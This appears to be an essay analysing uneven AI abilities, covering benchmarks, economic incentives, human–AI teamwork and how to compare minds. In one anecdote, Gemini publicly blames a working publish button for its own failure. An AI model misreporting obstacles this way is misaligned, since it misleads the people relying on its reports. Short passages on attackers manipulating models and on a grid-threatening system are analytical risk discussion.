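ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions, is the most striking recent case of a disappearing weakness. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the games require a player to cope with novelty and ambiguity, plan ahead and adapt. When ARC Prize released them in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%. In *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, ddxgz reported that the next models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, and took this as evidence of a huge gap between people and machines. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September under the same standard conditions.

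A straight-line extrapolation of the spring results would have predicted almost no progress. Improvement is hard to foresee from a score near zero, because a model may have most of the skills a game requires and still fail to finish it. For example, if a game requires five steps and a model gets each right half the time, it will finish about 3% of its attempts. If its success rate per step rises to 90%, it will finish 59%.

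It is harder to say how general the improvement is. People and programs had played over a million of these games when ARC Prize published its analysis of the spring models. The analysis compared the models' recorded reasoning with a written strategy for every public game to find where the models went wrong. Such records help developers improve a model's ability to adapt, but they may also make it better at this kind of game in particular.

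Vision has improved more steadily. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) examines each ability in which GPT-5 lost points and what it would take to fix it. Adam Khoja also co-wrote the ten-part definition. On part of a test of spatial reasoning called SPACE, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. The human lead shrank from 45 points to 18 in fifteen months. But on another test, which involves judging whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance.

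Khoja and Hiscott suspect that some apparent failures of reasoning are failures of vision. Leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when given a description of each puzzle instead of the picture. An engineer found that enlarging ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic made models do much worse, although a person would hardly notice the difference. If poor vision is the cause, improving it could remove weaknesses in several other abilities. But progress on one visual test doesn't guarantee progress on the next. GPT-6 Astra, a year after GPT-5, scored 53.6% on everyday pictures.

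Until recently, AI models were weak at using computers. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes an experiment in which several models competed to sell merchandise online. Gemini sold some, then wrote a blog post complaining that the shop's publish button did not respond. The button worked, but Gemini had not clicked it properly. More systematic evidence comes from OSWorld, a set of ordinary tasks on a real desktop. In 2024, people completed about 72% of them and the best model completed 12%. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting 75% for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version of the test. The 60-point gap had closed in two years, though this does not make the model as good as an office worker, whose tasks are often longer and less clearly defined.

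Models have improved much less at learning after deployment. Hendrycks and colleagues test this by asking a model, for example, to recall the name of someone the user introduced yesterday, or to format a balance sheet to match a standard discussed earlier in the week. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero because their parameters stay fixed after training. Developers partly get around this by giving a model a very large amount of text or letting it search its own notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they give a false impression of generality.

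A workaround that did everything human memory does would still count as an ability. Their more important objection is that these workarounds break down. Rereading weeks of notes is slow and expensive, and it can overload the model's attention. It may also fail to build the skill that comes from practice. Khoja and Hiscott think ordinary engineering will fix most of GPT-5's other weaknesses, but that fixing its memory will take a breakthrough, perhaps on the scale of the first reasoning models.

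Khoja and Hiscott nevertheless report Khoja's estimate of a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Such a model would need more than half marks for storing memories, even with full marks for everything else. In a later note on the essay, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident. Progress towards his forecast is hard to check because Hendrycks and colleagues' website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

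Robotics is the current test of Moravec's claim that evolution's oldest skills are the hardest to engineer. Coey thinks AI is doing well on abilities that natural selection rewarded, such as face recognition, language, working out what others think, and social understanding. Models can learn all four from text and pictures, at least in part, but on the picture test GPT-6 Astra did worse on social questions than on anything else. Skills that require hands are further behind. In the November test of nine models steering a simulated robot, none could load a washing machine, while models of that period were producing research mathematics. This fits Moravec's claim, but the test used general models, and systems trained specifically for robots might have done better.

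### Four reasons to expect unevenness to last

In her talk, Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, gave four reasons why AI abilities might stay uneven for a long time. Her audience mostly expected AI to become very powerful soon. Some thought the unevenness would vanish with "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that could do everything a human remote worker does. Others thought AI would learn to do AI research and then fix its own weaknesses. Toner accepts that they may be right.

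The first is that some tasks are easier to verify than others, so reinforcement learning improves AI more at those tasks. A business strategy, for example, is hard to judge because its results may take years. Toner's other example is planning a child's summer, which involves overlapping camps, reviews and friends' arrangements. This is not intellectually demanding, but it has no obvious reward signal.

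*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) gives this reason a mathematical form. It treats training as a limited amount of adjustment to a model's parameters, and proves that if most of the adjustment keeps going to a few abilities, the gains across abilities must differ by at least a certain amount. More training towards the same narrow objective need not reduce this unevenness. But the theory predicts that neglected abilities can recover if developers add objectives aimed at them. It does not predict whether training will stay concentrated.

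The record supports Toner on the speed of progress more than on its limits. GPT-4 had full marks for writing in 2023, before developers relied heavily on automatic checking, because its pretraining included so many examples. So an ability can improve without an automatic checker if there is enough good text about it. Developers can also make tasks easier to check by breaking them up. For example, a program can check that a child's summer plan covers every week and stays within the budget, though only the child can judge whether the summer was fun.

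Toner's second reason is that a model can only use the context it receives. A code base is ideal because it is all text. She contrasts this with a colleague's work managing her research centre's finances. The colleague has to use several awkward online portals, know which guidance is out of date, and stay on good terms with the people who can approve an exception. Most of this is unwritten, and what a model learned about one university's system might help little at another.

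Better computer use removes part of this obstacle, because a model that can operate a portal does not need somebody to copy the contents for it. The rest depends on memory, because people learn on the job whom to ask. Toner's second reason is therefore quite strong for as long as models cannot learn this way, but one breakthrough could weaken it in many occupations at once.

Her third reason is that some settings have adversaries. A scientist who asks a model for help doesn't want it to fail, but customers, hackers and enemy armies may want it to. Models were becoming harder to manipulate when Toner spoke, though determined people could still do it. Small failure rates matter much more there. If a model resists 99.9% of attempts to trick it, an attacker who can make a thousand different attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

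People also fall for tricks, so this reason does not show that models are weaker than people. But an attacker can practise on one copy of a model and then use whatever works against every other copy, which no one can do with a bank clerk. Image classifiers still have a problem of this kind, adversarial examples, which researchers discovered more than a decade ago. Of Toner's four reasons, this one has the least to do with a model's average ability and seems the least likely to disappear as that ability improves.

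The fourth reason is the difference between cognitive and physical work. Toner points out that many people now define AGI as AI that can do cognitive tasks, which already assumes a very uneven result. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind, so a system could score all 100 of their points and still be unable to fold a shirt.

Toner also argues that the boundary between physical and cognitive tasks is unclear. Her husband is a chemist who builds and adjusts his own equipment. An older scientist could in principle have advised him by video call, which would make the advice a remote and therefore cognitive task, but the adviser's judgement came from decades of handling equipment. If she is right, weakness at physical work could cause weaknesses in areas that look purely intellectual. That is plausible in work like his, but models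 have learned a good deal about cloth and cats from text, and text about laboratory work may likewise convey more of this experience than she assumes. Settling the question would require comparing models directly with experienced scientists.

Toner says that continued jaggedness is compatible with AI becoming better than humans at most or all things in the long run. Her analogy is a box with hot fluid rising from below and cold fluid sinking from above. The temperature will even out in the end, but for a long time the box is full of swirls, and their locations can't be predicted from the final state. Morris and colleagues expect the frontier to stay jagged, but admit that a sufficiently advanced system might learn to remove its own relative weaknesses.

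### Which abilities get tested

All these trends depend on which tests researchers choose, and that choice can exaggerate or understate them. A test that the latest models already pass is of little use for measuring progress, so researchers look for tasks that models fail and replace them once models succeed.

The newest tests can hide a machine's progress, because testers often choose abilities at which it is still behind people. Suppose a machine is behind at 40 abilities out of 100 one year, 20 the next and 10 the year after, and each year testers publish ten new tests of abilities at which it is still behind. It will do worse than people on all ten every year, although it has lost three quarters of its weaknesses. ARC-AGI has had three versions because new tests were needed to find where machines were still behind.

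Following one test over time gives the impression that the unevenness is shrinking. Testers chose the test because models did badly on it, so there is usually plenty of room for improvement. Once it becomes well known, companies also have a reason to train for it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that some companies train on questions very similar to those in the tests, and recommend rewording the questions to check whether the ability is real.

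A subtler bias comes from the need to mark the answers. A test is much easier to run when a program can check the results, but tasks that can be checked this way are also suitable for reinforcement learning. Measured abilities will therefore tend to improve faster than unmeasured ones. For example, a machine might start with 40 points for each of ten abilities, only seven of which can be checked automatically. If training raises those seven to 90 and the other three to 60, a gap of 30 points opens between the two groups, but tests that cover only the seven will show no unevenness before or after training. The untested abilities could include business strategy and managing a room full of people with different aims.

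Choosing which abilities to measure before looking at how models perform can reduce the first two problems. Zhou and colleagues do this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), later published in *Nature*. They wrote 18 scales for rating what a task demands, including logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other minds. *Scales++* (2025), which uses most of these scales, explains that a language model rates each task from 0 to 5 on every scale. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, the approach assumes that all cognitive tasks draw on a moderate number of shared abilities, which people, animals and machines may have to different degrees.

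The ratings separate how hard a test is from how able a model is. Suppose a model solves 90% of tasks that demand reasoning at level 2, half of those at level 4 and 10% of those at level 5. Its reasoning ability is then about 4, the level at which it succeeds half the time. A researcher who tests it mostly at level 2 will report that it can reason, and one who tests it mostly at level 5 will report that it can't. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) says that AI can reason, but only up to a point, and that such differences between tests explain much of the long dispute over whether it can. Researchers can also use the method, described in Microsoft's *ADeLe*, to predict how a model will do on a new task by comparing the model's abilities with the task's demands.

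Fixed scales would let researchers compare models released several years apart, even after every individual test had gone out of date. But the ratings come from GPT-4o, which may misjudge what a task requires, and the sixteen scales that *Scales++* lists don't cover movement or touch. The same level on two scales may not represent the same human achievement, so calculating a jaggedness index would still require scores from people. Tasks without a clear right answer would also remain hard to mark, even if a scale described their demands precisely.

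## Is there reason to build machines that duplicate human abilities?

A machine may lack an ability because nobody knows how to build it, or because nobody will pay for it. Epoch AI describes a "contingent" world in which each ability needs separate work. In that world, machines will catch up in people's strongest areas only if somebody expects to profit from it. Billions of people can judge a scene or fold a shirt, so a machine that does these things equally well earns its owner only the wages it saves, though these could be substantial.

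### What companies gain from human-like machines

Labour is the largest cost in almost every company's budget, as the economist Erik Brynjolfsson points out in *The Turing Trap* (2022). Cutting that cost is often easier than finding new customers, and many investors like businesses that can grow without hiring. A manager can also replace a person with a machine at one task, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the results improve. Stairs, vans and office software already suit human bodies and habits, so a machine with human abilities could use them as they are.

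It is hard for researchers to think of a project that is new, useful and achievable, and Brynjolfsson notes that copying a human ability is a safe choice because people prove it is possible. Governments add to the incentive through taxes. Brynjolfsson compares two firms that each make a billion dollars in profit with AI, one with a thousand employees and one with none. Both may owe the same corporate tax, but only the firm with employees pays payroll taxes, and its workers also pay income tax. In the United States in 2021, the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains.

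Some AI companies have also made AGI a stated goal. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) quotes an interview in which Hassabis said that AGI would have "consistency of intelligence across the board", unlike today's jagged systems. This goal is closer to covering the full range of human abilities than to copying human performance at each one, since few customers would pay for a machine that does arithmetic as slowly as a person.

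The value of fixing a machine's weakness depends on whether a person can do that part of the job instead. Coey models a job as a series of tasks whose success rates multiply. Suppose a machine succeeds at three tasks 99%, 99% and 30% of the time, and a person succeeds at them 80%, 80% and 90% of the time. The machine alone completes the whole job 29% of the time, and the person alone 58%. If each task goes to whichever is better at it, they complete the job 88% of the time. Raising the machine's worst score to 90% would let it reach 88% alone. If the job can't be split, this would triple the machine's success rate. If the job is easy to split, it would only save the cost of the person. Coey thinks companies may have strong incentives to make messy jobs easier to divide, which would let them use a machine with uneven abilities without fixing its weaknesses.

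### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson thinks the incentives to duplicate people are too strong. He distinguishes automation, in which machines take over what people already do, from augmentation, in which they help people do something new. In his thought experiment, the legendary craftsman Daedalus automates all the work of Greece 3,500 years ago, from herding sheep to bloodletting. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots, but their health and living standards would still have been far below ours. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. Brynjolfsson cites an estimate that 60% of people work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

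The example shows that automating a fixed list of tasks has limited value, but it doesn't show that duplicating human *abilities* has limited value. The ancient Greeks probably had much the same natural abilities as the people who later invented vaccines and jet engines. Machines with those abilities could have invented things as well as made pots.

Brynjolfsson's argument about power avoids this problem. People whose work is indispensable can insist on a share of what they help to produce. Nobody can take away the knowledge in a worker's head, but once a machine has the same knowledge, its owner can copy it and control who uses it. A fully automated economy could in principle share its income widely, but people who no longer contributed to production would be in a weak position if the owners changed their minds. Brynjolfsson calls this the "Turing Trap", in which people without power have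 no way to improve their circumstances.

Brynjolfsson doesn't expect markets to prevent it. Economists can prove that competitive markets are efficient under certain conditions, but the proof fails when inventions change what an economy can produce or when outsiders are harmed. When a factory closes, for example, the damage spreads to families and towns. He wants governments to stop favouring capital over labour in the tax system, and researchers to work on problems that are easy for machines and hard for people.

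Median wages have risen more than tenfold since 1820, which gives his view some support, but he warns that this growth may not continue. Some of his evidence about the limits of automation also predates today's language models. In 2018, he and two colleagues reported that, of 950 occupations, they found none in which machine learning could do every task.

### Comparative advantage

A machine that covers people need not leave them without work. Suppose that a machine and a person can each do two jobs at these rates:

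| | Analyses per hour | Site visits per hour | Cost of one visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 20 | 5 analyses |
| Person | 2 | 4 | half an analysis |

The machine is better at both jobs, but the person should make the visits. If the person makes four visits while the machine does analyses, together they complete 4 visits and 100 analyses in an hour. If the machine makes the four visits and the person does analyses, they complete only 82 analyses. Economists call this comparative advantage. Who should do a job depends on what each worker gives up by doing it, not on who is faster.

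Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a decent wage, however. If a firm can buy unlimited machine hours at $1 each, and a machine can make four visits in 12 minutes, those visits cost the firm $0.20. The firm will therefore pay a person at most $0.20 for the hour it takes them to make four visits. Even when machines can do every task, the person still has a comparative advantage in visits but can't live on the pay.

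The most the person can earn depends on the price of machine time and the machine's speed at visits. If chips or electricity were so scarce that a machine hour cost $100, the person could earn up to $20. Doubling the machine's speed at visits would halve that limit, but doubling its speed at analyses would not change it as long as the price of machine time stayed the same. Cheap machine labour would also lower the price of many things the person buys, but not of things machines cannot produce more of, such as land.

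### When less jagged AI raises wages

Ide and Talamàs, economists at IESE Business School in Barcelona, argue that whether improving a machine's weak abilities hurts workers depends on how people and machines combine what they know. If it always did, workers would have a simple reason to prefer jagged AI.

In their model, every problem requires two kinds of knowledge. Machines know more than people about one kind and less about the other. All people are alike, and so are all machines. Nobody can tell how hard a problem is without trying it, so one side tries first and asks the other for help when it fails. There is more machine time than people can use, and the spare machines work alone. Competition sets the rent of a machine at what it could produce alone, so any extra value from working together goes to the person. When machines try first, the wage is

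wage = (1/c) × P(the person's help is useful, given that the machine asks)

where *c* is the fraction of the person's time that each request takes.

Ide and Talamàs compare two kinds of communication. With "superadditive" communication, the team can combine the machine's part of a solution with the person's part. With "additive" communication, the person can help only by solving the whole problem alone.

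Ide and Talamàs give an example in a July revision of the paper. Suppose that, of 100 problems, either the person or the machine can solve 10, only the machine can solve 30, only the person can solve 20, and neither can solve the remaining 40 alone, though together they could solve 30 of those. The machine then improves in its weak area and learns to solve, by itself, 5 of the 20 problems that only the person could solve and 25 of the 30 that used to need both of them.

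| | Requests for help | Solved with additive communication | Solved with superadditive communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 60 | 20 (33%) | 50 (83%) |
| After the improvement | 30 | 15 (50%) | 20 (67%) |

If each request takes all of the person's time, these percentages are also the wage, in units of output. With additive communication, the improvement raises the wage because the machine brings the person fewer problems that neither can solve. With superadditive communication, it lowers the wage because the machine now solves alone some problems that they used to solve together. The wage can fall even with additive communication. If the machine had learned 10 of the person's problems and 18 of the other 40, the person would have solved 10 of 32 requests, and the wage would have fallen slightly, to 31%.

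By contrast, in the January version of the model, improvements in the machine's strong area never lower wages. Ide and Talamàs also work out which AI would maximise wages. If communication is superadditive and people are good enough at one thing, wages are highest with a deliberately jagged machine, perfect where people are weak and as poor as possible where they are strong. If communication is additive and people are weak enough at one thing, wages are highest with AGI.

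They therefore agree with Brynjolfsson about human-like AI when people and machines can combine partial solutions, and may disagree with him otherwise. They take the machine's abilities as given, so they do not test his claim that inventors have the wrong incentives. Their model also leaves out political power.

A more serious limitation is that they measure wages in units of output, whose price never changes. In the example of site visits, this method would record a steady wage of four visits an hour even if the price of a visit fell to five cents. Their finding that AGI can maximise wages therefore doesn't rule out a wage of $0.20 an hour. Because they assume that people are all alike, their model also can't show whether some people lose while others gain. An earlier model, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023), allowed people to differ in a single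 kind of knowledge. AI raised total labour income, but people who knew exactly as much as the AI always lost.

### Do people and machines work well together?

A company that can easily combine a jagged machine with a person has less reason to fix the machine's weaknesses. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined how well such combinations work. They analysed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They calculated 370 effect sizes as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation.

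| How the combination compared | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| With people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| With whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, when creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, when people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

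On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the better of the two would have done better still by working alone.

One set of experiments suggests why. The AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. Working alone, people scored 55% on the reviews and 81% on the birds. With the AI's advice, they scored 69% and 90%. If their errors had been unrelated to the AI's, and they had always known whether to trust the AI or themselves, they would have reached 88% and 95%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. The consultants whom GPT-4 misled in 2023 may also have had trouble deciding when to trust it.

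In practice, people and AI may well make related errors. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that both may depend on the same literature, datasets and assumptions, in which case an AI adds little independent information. Machines would be less useful as partners if they came to share more of people's weaknesses.

The average may understate what good teamwork could achieve. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, too few to show whether that works better. Vaccaro and colleagues also left out tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone, which matter most for superadditive communication. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the same research and found that most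 experiments gave people little chance to learn how to work with the AI. Results were somewhat better when participants were told how their decisions had turned out, though the evidence is tentative.

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating successor to the 2024 study, reports that people working with AI outperform people alone by 0.53, based on 1,955 effect sizes. They do worse than the better of people or AI alone by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52), based on 171 effect sizes. This estimated loss is larger than in the 2024 study, but the intervals overlap, so the true loss may not have grown.

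In medicine, pairing doctors with AI has both succeeded and failed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors scored 76% on written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a Swedish breast screening trial of nearly 106,000 women, doctors using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual two readers, and had 44% less reading to do. The Swedish trial didn't test AI alone, so it can't show whether the doctors were still needed.

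Results like the one for GPT-4 give a company a reason to take people out of the process. But the gap between a team and an AI working alone can be a poor measure of what people contribute. In the example with additive communication, the team solved 60 problems and the machine alone solved 40. After the machine improved, the team solved 85 and the machine 70. The gap shrank from 20 problems to 15, yet the person's help became more valuable, because it now solved half of the problems the machine couldn't solve alone, up from a third.

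### How using AI changes human skills

Human abilities may themselves change as people come to rely on machines. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Margaret Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI to point out these growths. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

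Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him and suggested that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause. Zhou points to a possible mechanism in an earlier experiment, where people watching colonoscopy videos moved their eyes over a shorter distance when AI marked the growths. A habit of searching less could persist when the AI is off.

The study does not prove that AI caused the decline. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI or avoid it, and the patients differed between the two periods. The researchers adjusted for some of these differences, but Zhou thinks others may remain. They also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find. The average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly. Sánchez concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting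 such harms are.

Doctors can also perform better with AI even if they become worse without it. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that AI increased detection by doctors at every skill level in a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Whether doctors' abilities have declined therefore depends on whether they are tested with or without AI.

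People may also gain skills, because AI changes what is worth learning. In their July revision, Ide and Talamàs argue that when machines take over problems that people could already solve, existing skills lose value but further learning can become more valuable, because a larger share of the remaining problems are ones that people could solve with extra knowledge. If teams can combine partial solutions, people have little reason to study what the machine already does better, unless they can overtake it. Otherwise, people still need both kinds of knowledge, including the kind the machine is better at.

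Such choices could widen the gap between human and machine profiles even if the machines stayed the same. Suppose a machine scores 90 in mathematics and 50 at judging people, while a person scores 40 and 80. The average gap is 40 points. If the person leaves mathematics to the machine, and their mathematics score falls to 30 while practice raises their score at judging people to 85, the average gap grows to 47.5. The gap would shrink if the person instead used the machine to learn mathematics.

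## How minds with different strengths can be compared

If a machine is better at mathematics and a person is better at judging people, neither covers the other. Which of them counts as more intelligent then depends on how much weight each ability gets. Suppose a person scores 70 on each of three abilities, and a machine scores 95, 90 and 30. With equal weights, the machine is ahead by 71.7 to 70. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, its score is

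0.2 × 95 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.6 × 30 = 55

and the person is ahead by 70 to 55. If the first two abilities share the remaining weight equally, the lead changes hands when the third counts for 36% of the total. Raising the machine's third score to 71 would end this dependence on weights, because the machine would then cover the person and come out ahead whatever weights anyone chose.

### Choosing the weights

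Even with equal weights, the result depends on how somebody divided up the list of abilities. If the third ability is split into judging scenes and judging people, and the machine scores 30 on both, its average over the four abilities is 61.3 and the person is ahead again. The result also depends on the formula. Someone who thinks that great strengths should not make up for a severe weakness might multiply the three original scores and take the cube root, which gives the machine 63.5.

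Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that any single score for general intelligence is arbitrary. One researcher might sort all cognitive tasks into types, weight them, and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56. Another could always start from an equally plausible list and get a very different number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that a measure of general intelligence should favor the tasks people care about. Apes presumably have general intelligence although they are bad at spelling, and a dolphin that judged people by how well they cope in the sea would underrate their intelligence.

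However, a purpose can justify a weighting. Suppose the three abilities are calculation, drafting and dealing with clients, and an accountancy firm spends 45%, 45% and 10% of its time on them. The firm has good reason to use those percentages as weights, which put the machine ahead by 86.3 to 70. A nursery would have good reason to put most of the weight on the third ability. It might also insist on a minimum level of that ability, because skill at arithmetic can't make up for failing to notice a child in danger.

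These weights can change as machines improve. Once the machine has made calculation and drafting cheap, the firm's employees may spend most of their time working with clients, which people do better. A weighting based on last year's work would then overrate the machine's usefulness.

Many comparisons do not depend on how abilities are weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. The choice of weights matters when each mind is much better than the other at some things, as is the case with people and today's language models.

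### When would a machine count as AGI?

A threshold for AGI also needs a rule for combining abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a 2025 Google DeepMind statement that describes AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Other definitions require AI to match humans at every task, or to score high enough on average. The machine in the example shows how far apart these thresholds can be. Suppose its three abilities improve by 15, 20 and 10 points a year on a scale with no maximum, while the person stays at 70 on all of them.

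| Year | First ability | Second ability | Third ability | Mean | Threshold the machine reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 50 | 10 | 41.7 | None |
| 1 | 80 | 70 | 20 | 56.7 | Parity on most abilities |
| 2 | 95 | 90 | 30 | 71.7 | Parity on average |
| 6 | 155 | 170 | 70 | 131.7 | Parity on every ability |

If AGI requires parity with humans on every ability, its date is when the machine reaches human level on the last one. By then the machine is 85 points ahead of the person on one ability and 100 on another, so it has been far beyond the human level at most things for years without counting as AGI. Adding one more ability that is difficult for machines would delay the date again.

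An average avoids this problem but can hide serious gaps. On the ten-part definition by Hendrycks and his co-authors, a system could score 90% without being able to store any long-term memories. A standard based on "most" tasks can hide similar gaps, and it also depends on how one counts tasks.

Susan Schneider's warning that superintelligence could arrive without a humanlike stage applies to all three thresholds. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to climbing a mountain, where everyone who reaches the top must pass the three-quarter mark, but not by the same path. (They themselves reject even this picture, because they don't think there is a well-defined summit.)

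A machine that could shut down a power grid would be dangerous even if it couldn't load a washing machine, so governments or companies that wait for human-like AI before taking precautions could act too late. Assessing risk is another purpose that justifies giving some abilities more weight than others, in this case the few that could do the damage. Some weaknesses would still matter, because they might prevent the machine from using its strengths. For example, a system that cannot form lasting memories might fail at a plan that takes months, though a human accomplice could keep track of the plan for it.

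### Fair tests

Comparing two minds also requires scores that mean the same thing for both. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. An English speaker who once says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies stare longer at a puppet show in which an unsupported object floats than at one in which the object rests on something. This suggests that they expect things to fall, and that they drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands rather than because they know nothing about gravity.

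A fair test can also confirm a difference between minds. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract needed to speak English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer:

1. Limit machines like people. In the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, the networks saw pictures through a model of the human retina, and the alterations that fooled them were no longer too faint for people to notice. A cat that these networks took for a dog had acquired features that looked doglike to people too.
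2. Limit people like machines. Networks had confidently labelled some meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. They had no way to answer "black and white bars", because they could choose only from a fixed list. When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from the same kind of list, people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
3. Give each a suitable version of the task. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy collapses if the piece gets slightly smaller. Networks seemed to decline gradually instead. The experimenters had selected the pieces by testing people, however, and when another team selected pieces by testing networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed in the same way.

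Some differences between people and machines remain after allowing for their different limits. In one study, nine networks learned to tell whether one shape was inside another, but did little better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Firestone regards this as a real difference in competence, because neither poor eyesight nor a restricted list of answers could explain the failure. Those networks are now very old, but the same reasoning would apply to a new one.

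Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, think that researchers are quick to ask whether a language model succeeded for the wrong reasons, but seldom ask whether it failed for the wrong reasons. They call one such bias "auxiliary oversight": treating every failure as proof that the model lacks the ability, even though something else may have caused it. They describe three kinds of other cause.

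A test can make an extra demand that hides an ability. Researchers can ask a model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence, or they can check which one it gives the higher probability. The second method often shows a better command of grammar, because the model doesn't also have to judge the sentences. In another comparison, people outperformed models on complicated nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples, they did as well as people or better.

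A model may also have too little computation available. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that had to complete a sentence about a writer who needed larger jars for glow sticks because something was too big. After a few internal steps it favoured "jars", and after more steps it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Finally, two processes inside a model can interfere with each other. One network had learned a general method for a type of addition, but answers it had memorised earlier kept causing mistakes until further training removed those answers.

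It isn't always clear which of a test's demands are separate from the ability it is meant to measure. Language models can solve puzzles about sequences of letters, but do worse when the puzzle uses a shuffled alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell see this as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues attribute the drop to the counting that the shuffled version requires. If counting is a separate ability, the result lowers the level for counting in the model's profile, not the level for reasoning.

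One could explain away almost any failure like this, so such explanations need testing. Guo and his co-workers tested one by letting GPT-6 Astra re-inspect pictures with software tools. Its score rose only a little, so the lack of tools explains little of its weakness. An ability profile should also state the conditions behind each score. Competence is the better guide to what a machine might do after small changes, but someone who plans to use it soon needs to know how it performs under the conditions it will be used in.

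The human scores need the same scrutiny. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's name for judging others against an inflated view of human competence. The picture test that Astra did badly on is open to a mild version of this criticism because of how its questions were chosen.

### Does it matter how a machine does it?

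The second bias that Millière and Rathkopf describe, "mechanistic chauvinism", is denying that a model has an ability because it uses a different method from people. A model that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, even if no person adds that way. A model that has only memorised a huge table of sums cannot, because it will fail on sums that are not in the table.

One argument for using human thinking as the yardstick is that people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and that models learned from human text. One reply is that human thinking is a good place to start looking but should not be a requirement. If the definition of reasoning required neurons, no experiment could ever show that a computer reasons.

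Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, put more emphasis on method. They think intelligence is the process of trying, failing and revising, and that a finished proof or painting is only a trace of it. They call a machine "weakly equivalent" to a person if it produces the same outputs, and "strongly equivalent" only if it also shares seven features of the process, such as returning to a problem over time and deciding which problems are worth solving. They regard Centaur, the model that Binz and colleagues trained on human choices, as at best weakly equivalent. They do not require a machine to use the same algorithm as a brain, so they too reject mechanistic chauvinism.

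For an ability profile, a system's method matters mainly because it affects how the system performs outside the test. A memorised table and a general procedure may get the same score on familiar sums, but only the procedure will work on new ones. If two methods succeed equally well everywhere, they give the same profile. Richardson and colleagues would still say that one system might be more intelligent, but that is a disagreement about what intelligence is, not about what the systems can do.

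### Odd failures and high scores

Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose that people judging strange intelligence should not infer from one bizarre failure that a system lacks general intelligence, or from one high score, on an IQ test for example, that it has broad abilities.

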